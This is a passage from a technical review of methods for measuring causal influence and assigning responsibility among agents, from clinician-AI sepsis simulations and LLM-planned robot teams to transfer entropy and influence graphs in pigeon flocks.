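As the clinician's trust in the AI rose, the average AI-specific effect rose and the average clinician-specific effect fell, reaching 0 at complete trust. The clinician's path-specific effects showed a weaker pattern and were still positive when the clinician accepted every recommendation, which is the error described above.

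Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the measure could therefore reveal how far a clinician trusts an AI. That seems roundabout, because the algorithm already takes the clinician's policy as an input, and that policy includes the trust level. An observer could also count the overrides. The result is more useful as a check on the measure, which gives 0 in a case where the correct answer is known to be 0.

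At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's selected actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In these cases, the clinician's reaction would probably have saved the patient even if the AI's original recommendation had not changed. An auditor who looked only at the total effect would have blamed the original recommendation for most of these deaths.

The alternative treatments may still have been medically useful in the cases behind the 40% figure, because the clinician-specific effect is also high when the new treatment and the clinician's reaction could each have saved the patient on its own. The 40% covers only actions that had a good chance of reversing a death, meaning that the patient would have survived the round in which they died in the recorded data. An action that only postponed the death would count as a success.

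### Splitting the effect between agents and states

An agent-specific effect measures how much of the result one route could have produced, but it does not divide up the total effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues do this in a 2025 follow-up paper. The number of paths from an action to the outcome can grow exponentially with the length of the run, and many of the paths have no clear meaning, so they divide the effect into a part carried by the agents' later actions and a part carried by changes in the state, such as the patient's condition.

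The total agent-specific effect measures the agents' part. It counts every agent as an effect agent, including the one whose action the researcher changed, because that agent acts again later. An obvious measure of the states' part is the state-specific effect, which is the effect of the alternative action when all later actions stay as recorded. These two effects often don't add up to the action's total effect.

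The decomposition theorem uses a different second term. Leaving out the condition on $\tau$ to save space, it amounts to

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_a] - Y_\tau}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{mixed}}] - Y_\tau\bigr)}_{\text{through agents}} + \underbrace{\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y_a] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{mixed}}]\bigr)}_{\text{through states}}$$

The proof adds and subtracts the outcome of the mixed world. Triantafyllou and colleagues write the last bracket as minus the "reverse state-specific effect". This effect is the change in outcome from starting in the changed world and restoring the original action, while all the agents keep behaving as though the alternative action had been taken.

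The worked example is a failed sepsis run in which the clinician could have overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation. The patient would have received antibiotics either way.

| World | Treatment at step 10 | Later actions of both agents | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Ventilation | As recorded | 0 |
| Mixed | Ventilation | As if the patient had received vasopressors | 0.374 |
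| Changed | Vasopressors | As if the patient had received vasopressors | 0.82 |

Moving from the recorded world to the mixed one adds 0.374, the part of the effect that passes through the agents. Moving from the mixed world to the changed one adds 0.446, the part that passes through the patient's condition. These are the 45.6% and 54.4% of the total given earlier.

Triantafyllou and colleagues then use Shapley values to divide the 0.374 between the two agents. The clinician-specific and AI-specific effects can't serve as the shares because they may not add up to the joint effect. For instance, if either agent's reaction alone could save the patient, each would get credit for the full rescue. An agent's Shapley value is the change in the effect when that agent switches from its recorded actions to the ones it would have taken in the changed world, averaged over both orders in which the agents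 can switch. The AI's later recommendations get about 0.217 and the clinician's later decisions about 0.157.

### A planner that scores zero

The second test environment is a grid in which two robots, or "actors", collect coloured objects and deliver them. A language model from the Llama 2 family plans the work from another component's text descriptions of the situation, and gives instructions such as "pick up pink" or "go to green". The actors are small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to follow eight such instructions. Delivering a pink object gives a reward of 180, and delivering a green one gives 150. The actors also cross coloured cells that give random penalties, which are much lower for an actor carrying an object that matches the cell's colour.

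In the recorded run, both actors deliver pink objects and the team earns 183.2. The second actor is then forced to disobey and pick up a green object. The planner notices and sends that actor to the green delivery point, while the first actor carries on as before. In a sample of this changed run, the team earns 199.0, a gain of 15.8. The green object is worth 30 less than a pink one, but the second actor incurs 45 less in penalties and saves 0.8 by taking a shorter route.

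The first actor receives the same penalties in both runs (25, 25, 15 and 5, plus the small penalty for each step) because the counterfactual method keeps the random noise from the original run. These penalties therefore cancel out when the runs are compared. An ordinary rerun would have drawn new ones, and chance differences between the two sets would have affected the comparison.

This example also shows why the agents' part and the state-specific effect don't add up. To isolate the agents' part, Triantafyllou and colleagues let the second actor take the green route but charge it penalties as if it carried the pink object. To get the state-specific effect, they let it take the pink route but charge it as if it carried the green one. They report averages of discounted rewards (which count later rewards slightly less), but the published rewards allow a rough calculation for the single sampled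 run:

| Route of the second actor | Penalties as if carrying | Change in team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pink (recorded) | Pink | 0 |
| Green | Pink | about −119 |
| Pink | Green | about −180 |
| Green | Green | about +16 |

Changing only the route has an effect of −119, and changing only the object has an effect of −180, because in each case the object doesn't match the route. Changing both is a small improvement of +16, whereas adding the two separate effects gives −299. The theorem gives the correct total because it adds the effect of changing the route (−119) to the effect of changing the object once the route has changed (+135).

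One could also change the object first. The part carried by the states would then be −180 and the part carried by the agents +196. Both calculations are correct, but the agents' response is very harmful in one and very beneficial in the other. In the theorem, the agents' actions always change first, so any effect that comes from combining the two changes is counted in the states' part. The sepsis percentages also depend on this order and could differ if the treatment changed first. A statement like "45.6% of the effect passed through the agents" is therefore partly a matter of convention, and percentages make little sense when the two parts have opposite signs.

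The Shapley scores for the grid attribute all of the effect that passes through agents to the second actor. The first actor scores zero because it never responded to the change. The planner did respond, but it also scores zero because its instructions cannot move anything on the grid. If the planner is the only effect agent, it issues the new instruction while the second actor repeats its recorded moves, so the instruction has no effect.

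Yet the second actor went to the green delivery point because the planner told it to. The method counts this as the actor's contribution, since it copies the actor's moves from the changed world, whatever prompted them. The same would happen if the toy team had a messenger that passed the scout's signal on to the carrier. The carrier would get the whole score and the messenger would get nothing, although the signal wouldn't reach the carrier without it. An effect passes through an agent in this sense only if that agent's own actions change the environment. Agents that direct others or relay messages will tend to score zero, so a zero is weak evidence that an agent is idle.

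A second experiment on the grid changes the planner's action. The researchers force the planner to tell the second actor to pick up the green object. The total effect is the same as before, since the actor ends up with the same object, but now all of it passes through the second actor and the states' part is zero. This is because the planner can only affect the grid by getting an actor to do something, just as the scout in the toy example can only affect the result through the carrier.

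### A larger test on sepsis

Triantafyllou and colleagues then returned to the sepsis simulator. From 600 failed runs, they again kept only the alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8, which left 8,728. The sum of the clinician-specific and AI-specific effects differed from the two agents' joint effect by as much as 95%. Shapley scores always add up to the joint effect by definition, so this part of the test shows only how large the problem is.

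The trend with trust was not guaranteed, however. The clinician's share of the agents' part fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician accepted everything, leaving all of it to the AI. This matches the earlier experiment and suggests that averaging over orders of joining did not distort the measure.

The researchers also divided the states' part among the steps of each run. They asked how much of the uncertainty about that part would disappear if one learned the noise at step $k$:

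$$\text{score}_k = \frac{\text{variance removed by learning the noise at step } k}{\text{total variance}} \times \text{states' part}$$

In the sepsis example, nearly all of the score went to step 13, three steps after the alternative treatment. Knowing the patient's condition at that step would remove almost all the uncertainty in the estimate. Most runs also had only a few high-scoring steps among the 437 actions for which the part of the effect passing through states was sizeable and uncertain.

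It is tempting to read such a step as the moment when the patient's fate was decided, but the score measures uncertainty. If vasopressors were certain to raise the patient's blood pressure at step 11, and this saved the patient, step 11 could still score zero because there would be nothing to learn about it. In a fully deterministic environment the method can't divide the states' part at all. (The noise at each step also includes the randomness in the agents' choices at that step, so even the label "state" is a little loose.)

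### The clinician's 73.5% of the blame

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose using the decomposition to assign blame. Existing methods usually first identify actions that, if changed, would probably have prevented the failure, then assess how far each agent could have foreseen this. They argue that in the worked sepsis case, a clinician might be expected to predict how a treatment affects the patient, but not how the AI would react afterwards, especially if the clinician had never worked with that version of the AI. The clinician should then take 73.5% of the blame instead of all of it, made up of the 54.4% of the effect that passed through the patient's condition and the 19.1% that passed through the clinician's own later decisions.

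The idea behind this is reasonable, because people are generally less responsible for consequences they could not have foreseen, and a single total effect does not separate those out. The precision of the figure is harder to defend. It depends on the choice to change the agents' actions before the treatment, and on counting the 54.4% as foreseeable, although the algorithm calculated it with noise inferred from the rest of the run, which the clinician had not yet seen.

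The toy team shows that an agent's action can have a large counterfactual effect in hindsight even when the agent is not at fault. In an unlucky run, the scout goes to the correct side but the carrier fails to copy it. Sending the scout to the wrong side instead has a total counterfactual effect of 1, the highest possible, though nobody would blame the scout for its original choice.

A rule for assigning blame can also change how agents behave. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies how agents should choose their strategies if they know how responsibility will be divided. Under the proposed rule, a clinician who learned how the AI reacts to overrides would become responsible for those reactions too, so clinicians could limit their responsibility by not finding out.

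Triantafyllou and colleagues don't say who should bear the remaining 26.5%. It corresponds to the AI's reactions, but an obvious candidate is the AI's developer, who does not appear in the model. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants separately rated an AI, a human and the AI's developer as causes. They gave the developer the highest average rating, 70.9, against 63.9 for the AI and 62.0 for the human, and also considered the developer the most blameworthy. The three ratings add up to far more than 100, so participants were not dividing a fixed amount of causation the way the decomposition does.

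Hospitals may not need to divide responsibility at all. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for reviewing clinical failures that involve AI, avoids holding either the AI or the clinician wholly responsible. Reviewers trace where the risk entered, from the patient's data through the AI's output to the clinician's action, and then assign corrections such as retraining the model or redesigning the workflow. The agent and state scores could help with this review. For example, if the AI's later reactions had a large share of the effect, reviewers would have a reason to examine how it behaves after an override, whether or not they accept the 73.5% figure. In their paper on agent-specific effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues call for more empirical studies, and for checks against human intuitions and norms, before anyone uses the measure in practice.

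### The cost with many agents or long runs

The exact Shapley split needs an estimate for every group of agents, which means more than a million estimates for 20 agents. Triantafyllou and colleagues point to a sampling method whose computation grows only as $n(\log n)^2$ for $n$ agents and whose scores still add up to the total.

Long runs mainly add computation to the scores for individual steps, because each step needs its own variance calculation. The researchers suggest scoring blocks of consecutive steps together. If a single step usually dominates, a binary search can find it in about $\log h$ calculations for a run of $h$ steps. Their experiments involved two or three agents and at most a few dozen steps, which they consider typical of people working with an AI.

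Language models add to the computing time because every replay has to query each agent for its action in the new situation. On the grid, the planner took more than 90% of the time needed to sample one counterfactual run, even though it acted far less often than the two actors.

Estimating each agent's influence takes less computation if the team's reward is assumed to be a sum of separate contributions, one from each agent's action. The basic form of *COSAC*, the training method for agents that act in a fixed order, makes this assumption. It fits the contributions to a batch of completed runs, then uses the agents' policies to work out how the later agents would respond to a different action, without running the task or calculating the reward again. Each agent's credit then splits into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through later agents.

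In simple test problems, leaving the indirect part out of training gave clearly worse results when agents had a strong tendency to copy the agent before them. When they had no particular tendency to copy, training on the direct part alone worked as well or slightly better. However, separating the two parts this way assumes that contributions add up. They don't on the grid, because the green route is only worth taking with the green object.

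## What must be true for these estimates to be causal?

An estimate of influence is causal if it matches what would happen, or would have happened, with a different action. How much an observer has to assume depends on whether they have the agents' policies, a simulator they can rerun, or only logs of past runs.

### With the agents' policies

Jaques and colleagues measure influence on behaviour by changing one agent's action in the input to a teammate's policy network. The measured influence is causal as long as nothing else in the input changes.

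To make the estimates causal, the method holds fixed both the teammate's view of the environment and the memory inside its network, which carries information over from earlier steps. Suppose that in the toy team, the carrier saw the crate a moment ago and now ignores the scout. Its memory is still correlated with the scout's move because both depend on the crate. If we compared moments when the scout went left with moments when it went right, we would also be comparing different memories, and the carrier would appear to follow the scout. With the memory fixed, changing the scout's move doesn't change the carrier's action, so the method correctly finds no influence.

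The influencing agent also has to act first. If two agents each needed to know the other's action before choosing their own in the same step, neither could choose. Jaques and colleagues therefore divide the agents into two groups, and all the influencers act before the agents they can influence. Influence from one step to the next doesn't require this division, because the influencing action already comes first. But the observer must then let the environment and the teammate's memory respond to the altered action, since the influence reaches the teammate through them.

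Jaques and colleagues don't have to infer hidden noise, because they compare the action probabilities that the network computes before it randomly draws an action. For the same reason, their measure can't show whether the carrier would have gone the other way in a particular run.

### With a simulator that can be rerun

Observers who can't inspect the agents' networks can still choose an agent's actions at random and rerun the task. Nothing in the environment influences a random choice, so that choice and the teammates' behaviour can't have a common cause. Any consistent difference between what follows one action and what follows another is therefore an effect of the action.

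Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner (2019), in *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning*, relied on this when they used ordinary correlations to look for influence. In one simulation, three surveillance cameras earned rewards for watching the same objects at the same time, but only two of them could see the same area. When the cameras chose their settings at random, the correlation between one camera's settings and another's reward reliably identified those two.

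The researchers then let the cameras learn and gradually reduced the share of random actions. Detection from the cameras' horizontal angle worked well while at least about two thirds of the actions were random. With fewer random actions, some of the correlation measures identified the right camera only about 80% of the time. Rudolph and colleagues attribute this to learned behaviour, which tends to repeat. If two machines both alternate between settings 1 and 2, and happen to switch at the same moments, one machine's setting will correlate with the other's reward even if neither affects the other.

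Even when actions are randomised, a test can miss an influence if it doesn't look at the right combination of actions. In another of their examples, two robots use a two-man saw, which moves only if one pushes while the other pulls. When both choose at random, the saw moves half the time whatever the second robot does, so that robot's action doesn't correlate with the reward. Simple correlations did no better than guessing at detecting its influence. When the researchers separated the cases where the first robot pushed from those where it pulled, they detected the influence almost perfectly after 30 steps.

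### With only logs

Suppose the toy team gets a second scout, which also sees the crate and always goes to the crate's side. The two scouts agree in every run because the crate is a common cause of both moves. Neither scout influences the other, since if an experimenter forces one to the wrong side, the other still goes to the crate.

The usual remedy is to compare runs that had the same conditions. If the scouts made occasional, independent mistakes, an observer who had also logged the crate's position could look only at the runs where the crate was on the left. In those runs, one scout's mistakes would not predict the other's, so the apparent influence would disappear. But these scouts never make mistakes. The log contains no run in which a scout went to the wrong side, so the observer can't learn from it what the other scout would have done, no matter how many runs it covers.

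Many researchers have tried to recover causes from logs by using the order of events. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, trace this approach to the economist Clive Granger. A series of values $X$ "Granger-causes" a series $Y$ if the past of $X$ improves predictions of $Y$ beyond what the past of $Y$ already allows:

$$\text{Var}(Y_{t+1} \mid X_{\le t}, Y_{\le t}) < \text{Var}(Y_{t+1} \mid Y_{\le t})$$

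In the original version of the test, the analyst fits one linear model that predicts $Y$ from its own past and a second that also includes the past of $X$, then tests whether the second fits significantly better. This improvement must also remain after the analyst adds the past of every other recorded series.

Transfer entropy applies the same idea to uncertainty instead of prediction error. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments*, write it as

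$$T_{X \to Y} = H(Y_t \mid Y^-) - H(Y_t \mid Y^-, X^-)$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty, in bits, and the minus signs mark past values. Unlike Granger's linear models, it can pick up dependence of any form. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009) proves that the two measures differ only by a factor of 2 when the data follow a joint normal distribution.

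Neither measure solves the problem of the two scouts. Suppose the task repeats, with the crate on a random side each round, and the carrier moves one round after the first scout. The second scout sees the crate late, so it also moves one round after the first. The transfer entropy from the first scout to the carrier is about 0.53 bits, because the carrier copies the scout only 90% of the time. The transfer entropy from the first scout to the second is 1 bit, because the first scout's move perfectly predicts the second's. Transfer entropy is therefore almost twice as high for the false influence as for the real one. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes this as the common driver effect, in which information appears to pass from the process that receives a signal sooner to the one that receives it later.

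Recording the crate's position and including it in the test removes the false arrow from the first scout to the late scout, because the first scout's move then adds nothing to predictions of the late scout. But it also removes the true arrow from the first scout to the carrier, because the first scout's move exactly copies the crate's position and so adds nothing to predictions of the carrier either. *Information Flows?* (2015) uses other examples to make the general criticism that transfer entropy can overestimate the flow of information and underestimate influence.

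Butler and colleagues list the assumptions that would rule these errors out. Causal sufficiency means that no unrecorded process drives two of the recorded ones, and a log that omits the crate violates it. Faithfulness means, roughly, that if two series look independent once the analyst accounts for the others, they have no direct link, and the perfect scout violates it. Some newer methods don't assume causal sufficiency and can mark a pair of series as possibly sharing a hidden cause, but they don't identify the cause, and they need much more computation.

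Checking whether a relationship holds in many environments may not help either. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that a hidden common cause can produce relationships just as stable as causal ones. Its method looks for environments where something has disturbed a particular link, so it again depends on interventions, though the analyst doesn't need to know in advance where they occurred.

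Pina and colleagues cite transfer entropy, without calculating it, to motivate a training method that withholds the team's reward from lazy agents. In their simulated warehouse, an agent counts as a cause of the reward if it is carrying a box when the reward arrives or just before. The team did much better with this rule, but researchers who knew the task supplied the causal knowledge.

### Convergent cross mapping and the pendulum predator

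Convergent cross mapping comes from ecology and reverses Granger's logic. If $X$ drives $Y$, then the history of $Y$ contains traces of $X$, so it should be possible to reconstruct $X$ from $Y$. Butler and colleagues illustrate this with two equations:

$$X_t = 3.9\,X_{t-1}(1 - X_{t-1})$$
$$Y_t = 3.7\,Y_{t-1}(1 - Y_{t-1} - 0.2\,X_{t-1})$$

$X$ drives $Y$ and not the reverse. But two successive values of $Y$ are enough to solve the second equation for $X_{t-1}$, and the first equation then gives $X_t$. The past of $Y$ already contains everything the past of $X$ could add, so a Granger test can miss the influence of $X$ on $Y$. Butler and colleagues warn that the test can also falsely report that $Y$ influences $X$.

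The method describes each moment by the current value of $Y$ and several earlier values. It finds other moments when $Y$ had a similar recent history, averages the values of $X$ at those moments, and checks how well the averages correlate with the actual values of $X$. If $X$ drives $Y$, the correlation should rise as the recording gets longer, which is the "convergence" in the method's name.

Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, applied it to three predators chasing a faster prey. They compared three kinds of team:

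- "Chasers" head straight for the prey and ignore one another.
- "Spring" predators also head for the prey, but simulated springs pull them into formation.
- Learning predators use MADDPG, a training method in which a separate network sees every agent's actions during training.

The prey is a common cause of the predators' movements, since they all follow it. Barton and colleagues dealt with this by replacing one predator's movement with that of a double pendulum, which swings chaotically and independently of the prey. If the teammates' movements still carried information about that predator, a shared target could not be the reason. The causal conclusion depends on this intervention at least as much as on the cross mapping.

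The pendulum clearly influenced the Spring predators. It had no detectable influence on the Chasers and at most a slight influence on the learning predators, even though the learning predators earned far more reward than the other two. Barton and colleagues conclude that good performance does not prove coordination.

That much seems right, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the learning predators did not coordinate. They had trained with teammates that chased prey, and may have coordinated with such teammates while ignoring one that swung like a pendulum. The result for the Chasers also suggests that the method may miss indirect influence. The prey presumably dodged the pendulum predator, which should have changed the Chasers' paths because they follow the prey, but the method didn't detect this. Butler and colleagues note that cross mapping is sensitive to noise and can report influence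 in both directions when one series strongly drives another. Jaques and colleagues make a similar point about random effects, which are common in trained teams.

### Why perfect experiments don't settle a single run

Suppose the observer has the policies, a simulator and unlimited reruns. In one recorded run of the original toy team, the crate was on the left and both the scout and the carrier went left. Would the team have failed if the scout had gone right?

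The answer was 1 for the original carrier, which literally copies or reverses, and 8/9, or 0.889, for the carrier that compares a random number with a threshold. In any single run, the noise makes a carrier behave in one of four ways, and the two carriers mix these differently:

| What the carrier would do in this run | Copy-or-reverse carrier | Threshold carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Go wherever the scout goes | 0.9 | 0.8 |
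| Go wherever the scout doesn't go | 0.1 | 0 |
| Go left regardless | 0 | 0.1 |
| Go right regardless | 0 | 0.1 |

Both carriers go left 90% of the time after the scout goes left, and 10% of the time after the scout goes right. We could tell them apart only by seeing how the same carrier responds to both moves with the same noise, but each run shows only one response.

Reusing the simulator's stored random numbers gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on how the code turns a random number into an action. Two programmers could write the same policy in the two ways shown in the table, and an auditor would get a different answer from each program. For a software agent, one could argue that the right answer is the one given by the code it actually runs, but a real patient or a human teammate has no such code.

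Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that agent-specific effects are also not identifiable when the outcome lies more than one step after the action, meaning that models with the same observable behaviour can give different values. This holds even for the average over many runs and with data from interventions, because the mixed world requires two versions of the state after the action, both with the same noise. The chosen agents respond to one version, and the outcome develops from the other.

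Their solution is to assume noise monotonicity. For each variable, someone puts the possible values in an order. The assumption says that raising the noise, with the direct causes held fixed, can never move the variable down the order:

$$u_1 < u_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(pa, u_1) \preceq f(pa, u_2) \quad \text{for all values } pa \text{ of the direct causes}$$

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a simpler way to think about such conditions, which is that an outcome keeps its rank when the action changes. A result in the top tenth of possible outcomes under the action taken would still have been in the top tenth of those possible under the other action.

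The threshold carrier satisfies the condition when its actions are ordered left, then right, because a higher random number can only move it from left to right. The copy-or-reverse carrier violates the condition because switching its noise from "copy" to "flip" moves it from left to right when the scout is on the left, but from right to left when the scout is on the right.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that if the noise terms are independent and every state and action is noise-monotonic in a known order, the agent-specific effect in a recorded run has a single value, which the ordinary probabilities determine. Their proof uses a formula for the probability that a variable $X$ takes the value $x$ in one situation and, with the same noise, $x'$ in another. With $F$ for the probability that $X$ is at or below a value in the order, and $F^-$ for the probability that it is strictly below,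 the formula for two situations is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \min[F(x), F'(x')] - \max[F^-(x), F'^-(x')]\bigr)$$

The probability that the carrier goes left if the scout goes left and would go right if the scout went right is min(0.9, 1) − max(0, 0.1) = 0.8. The carrier did go left after the scout went left, which had probability 0.9, so the probability that it would have gone right if the scout had gone right is 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.889.

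No data can show that the noise-monotonicity assumption is false. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that for any team, and any choice of orders, there is a noise-monotonic model that reproduces the team's behaviour exactly. They write in their 2025 paper that the assumption limits only which counterfactuals the model can give, not what the agents or the environment can do.

Assumptions other than monotonicity can also work. Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity*, note that most results on identifying counterfactuals still rely on monotonicity or something similarly restrictive. They prove that a different set of conditions, based on whether one can work backwards from an outcome to its noise, is also enough. An observer still needs some reason to believe that the chosen conditions hold.

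### The wrong order in a six-agent team

Reversing the order makes no difference when there are only two actions, left and right. But with three or more actions, two models that differ only in the order can fit the same data perfectly and give different answers. Suppose a carrier is equally likely to go left or wait in one situation, and equally likely to go left or right in another. It was in the first situation and went left. If the order is left, wait, right, it would certainly have gone left in the second situation too. If the order is wait, left, right, it would certainly have gone right in the second situation.

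Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how much this matters in an environment whose equations they had written, so they knew the correct answers. Six agents start at one node of a graph and cross it column by column, moving up, straight or down at each step. They succeed if exactly two agents end up at each of the three final nodes. All six share a policy that tends to steer them away from crowded nodes, but each also moves at random, from 5% of the time for the first agent to 30% for the sixth.

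The researchers collected 500 failed runs and found 854 alternative actions that would each have had at least a 75% chance of rescuing the run. They calculated the correct agent-specific effects for these actions, then repeated the estimates with deliberate mistakes. The estimates stayed fairly close to the correct values, especially low ones, when each agent's assumed rate of random moves was off by up to 5 percentage points. Putting the three actions in the wrong order often caused large errors.

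Triantafyllou and colleagues call it interesting that the exact reverse of the correct order produced only small errors. This follows from their formula, which gives the same value when every order is reversed, so the small errors probably came from using only 100 random draws per estimate. Three actions therefore have six possible orders but only three different models. An order picked at random has a one in three chance of giving the right model, and more data would not improve those odds.

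The sepsis results depend on this too, because Triantafyllou and colleagues knew only the simulator's probabilities and had to choose the orders themselves. They repeated the analysis in their first paper with five other randomly chosen sets of orders and found similar trends as the clinician's trust in the AI rose. This supports the trends, which average over thousands of actions, but not the later paper's exact figures for single runs, such as the 73.5% of the blame assigned to the clinician. Individual values can change a lot while their average stays the same.

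### Bounds instead of a single answer

An observer who doesn't want to choose between models can report the full range of answers that fit the data. For the carrier, the 90% and 10% figures leave one unknown in the table, the share of runs in which it would go left regardless. That share can be anything from 0 to 0.1, so the probability that the team would have failed is between 0.889 and 1. The threshold carrier gives the lowest value and the copy-or-reverse carrier gives the highest.

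Noise monotonicity can therefore push an estimate to one end of the range the data allow. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) proves a related result for systems in which the cause and everything it affects have two possible values. If raising a cause can never lower its effect, the probability that the outcome would have happened without the cause is as high as the data allow, so the cause gets the least credit. In the toy run, the assumption gives the scout the smallest share of the credit for the team's success that the data allow.

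A range of 0.889 to 1 is narrow enough to be useful, but the range can be much wider. Suppose the bystander can see the scout but goes left half the time whatever the scout does. It may be tossing a coin, in which case the scout's move never affects what it does, or it may be copying the scout in half of the runs and doing the opposite in the other half, in which case the scout's move always does. The range for a single run is therefore 0 to 1, even though the scout's average influence on the bystander, by the measure of Jaques and colleagues, is 0 in both cases.

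Uncertainty also builds up over time. Suppose ten carriers stand in a line, each copying the one before with probability 0.9, and all of them go left. The probability that the last would have gone right if the scout had gone right is between (8/9)¹⁰, or about 0.31, and 1. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) warns that uncertainty compounds this way, and finds that bounds calculated without extra assumptions are often loose or completely uninformative.

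Most practical bounds therefore rely on additional assumptions. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses two. Under counterfactual stability, an outcome would have changed only if the intervention made some other outcome more likely relative to it. Counterfactual monotonicity, which differs from noise monotonicity, means roughly that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual, and that possible outcomes that didn't occur can't become more likely.

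Stability alone gives a single value in both toy cases. Moving the scout doesn't change the bystander's odds, so the bystander would have done the same thing. The carrier can never reverse the scout, so its value is 0.889. These are sensible defaults, but data can't confirm them, just as they can't confirm noise monotonicity. In general, stability narrows the range but doesn't reduce it to one value. An analyst can at least report the range with and without the assumptions, so readers can see how much of the precision comes from them.

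### Unfamiliar actions, learned models and changing policies

A replacement action may be one the team has never encountered. If the observer has the teammates' real networks, the result is still causal, because the networks would respond that way. But it may be of little use for explaining how the team coordinates, as with the predators that faced a pendulum. The way Jaques and colleagues calculate influence reduces this risk. They compare the teammate's action probabilities after the influencing agent's real action with an average over all the actions that agent might have taken. The average weights each action by how likely the agent was to take it, so unlikely actions have little effect on the score. But an agent that always does the same thing in a given situation then scores 0 there, because the average covers only its real action. The toy scout always goes to the crate, so an observer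 can measure its influence only by forcing it to make moves it would never make.

Some observers have to replace the real teammate with a learned model of it. Jaques and colleagues did this in one experiment, where each agent learned to predict the others' next actions from their previous actions and its own view. Such a model has to represent the teammate's policy and memory, and how the environment works. Errors in the model make the influence estimates noisy, so an agent received the influence reward only when the teammate was in view, because the predictions were more accurate then.

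These errors can be systematic. If a model is trained on logs of the two scouts and the crate is not among its inputs, it will predict the second scout's move perfectly from the first one's. It would also predict that the second scout would follow if the first went the wrong way. This calculation looks like an intervention on a policy, but it has all the problems of an estimate made directly from the logs.

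Finally, the policies must stay fixed while the observer collects data. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) show what happens when policies change. They calculated transfer entropy between agents from separate runs, which had never interacted, so every link the test reported was false. The standard test shuffles one agent's actions 200 times and checks whether the real sequence predicts the other agent better than nearly all the shuffled ones. It should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time.

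When the data covered all of training, the test reported influence in 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in the other. All the agents acted mostly at random at first and gradually less so. An agent's recent actions therefore show roughly how far training has progressed, which helps predict the actions of any other agent that is still learning. Shuffling destroys this information, so the real sequence almost always predicts better than the shuffled ones. Ignoring weak links would not have separated false links from real ones, because their strengths overlapped.

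Papadopoulos and Psannis compared three remedies:

| Treatment of the data | False alarms, social dilemma | False alarms, coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.95% |
| Discard the early part of training | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Account for the stage of training | 5.05% | 8.55% |
| Shuffle only within short blocks of training | 5.25% | 5.50% |

Shuffling within blocks works because an agent's behaviour changes little during each block, so the shuffled sequences keep the same trend as the real one. It also found more of the weak links that the researchers had inserted. At one link strength in the social dilemma, it found 82.5% of them, compared with 58% for the method that accounts for the stage of training. Discarding the early part of training was not enough in the coordination game, where many agents kept changing their behaviour after they had stopped reducing their random actions.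 In a version of the social dilemma with four learning agents per run instead of one, all three remedies left too many false alarms, with rates of 8.2% or higher.

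## Can an influence graph show who leads, follows or free-rides?

A team of ten agents has 90 ordered pairs, so even perfect causal estimates leave an observer with 90 numbers to read. An influence graph shows these numbers as arrows. An observer might label the agent with the thickest outgoing arrows the leader, the agents its arrows point to followers, and an agent with no arrows a free-rider. Whether these labels are correct depends on how the researcher drew the arrows and on facts about the team that the graph leaves out.

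### From scores to arrows

Biologists draw similar graphs for animal groups. Nagy, Ákos and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks*, fitted homing pigeons with GPS loggers and tracked flocks of up to ten birds. For each pair of birds $i$ and $j$, they calculated

$$C_{ij}(\tau) = \langle \mathbf{v}_i(t) \cdot \mathbf{v}_j(t+\tau) \rangle$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i(t)$ is bird $i$'s direction of flight at time $t$, written as an arrow of length 1, and the angle brackets mean an average over time. The product is 1 when the two directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers then found the delay $\tau$ that gives the highest average. If bird $j$'s direction best matches the direction bird $i$ had 0.4 seconds earlier, the graph gets an arrow from $i$ to $j$.

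The arrow's direction depends on which bird turned first. Nagy and colleagues did not intervene on any bird, so two birds that reacted to the same landmark at different speeds would also get an arrow. A whole flock of such birds would look like a strict hierarchy. If bird A reacts before B, and B before C, then A also reacts before C, so the arrows can never form a loop. Only 3 of the 15 flights contained loops, far fewer than randomly drawn arrows would produce, but this could result from either leadership or differences in reaction time.

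A researcher also has to decide how strong a relationship must be before drawing an arrow for it. With a minimum correlation of 0.5, 63% of the pairs had a clear leader and follower. For a combined graph of several flights, Nagy and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.99, which left 24 arrows among nine birds. A missing arrow can therefore mean that two birds' directions did not match closely enough, or that they did but neither bird consistently turned first. The second case is common. *Reciprocal relationships in collective flights of homing pigeons* (2011) found that the most frequent delay between two pigeons is zero, and argues that one-way arrows may not be enough to explain how a flock behaves.

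The length of the time window matters too. *Inferring social influence in animal groups across multiple timescales* (Sridhar, Davidson and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to pigeons and schools of small fish, using windows of 7, 15, 30 and 60 seconds and keeping only the strongest leader for each follower. In short windows, influence was spread fairly evenly over the group, while in long windows a few individuals had much more than the rest.

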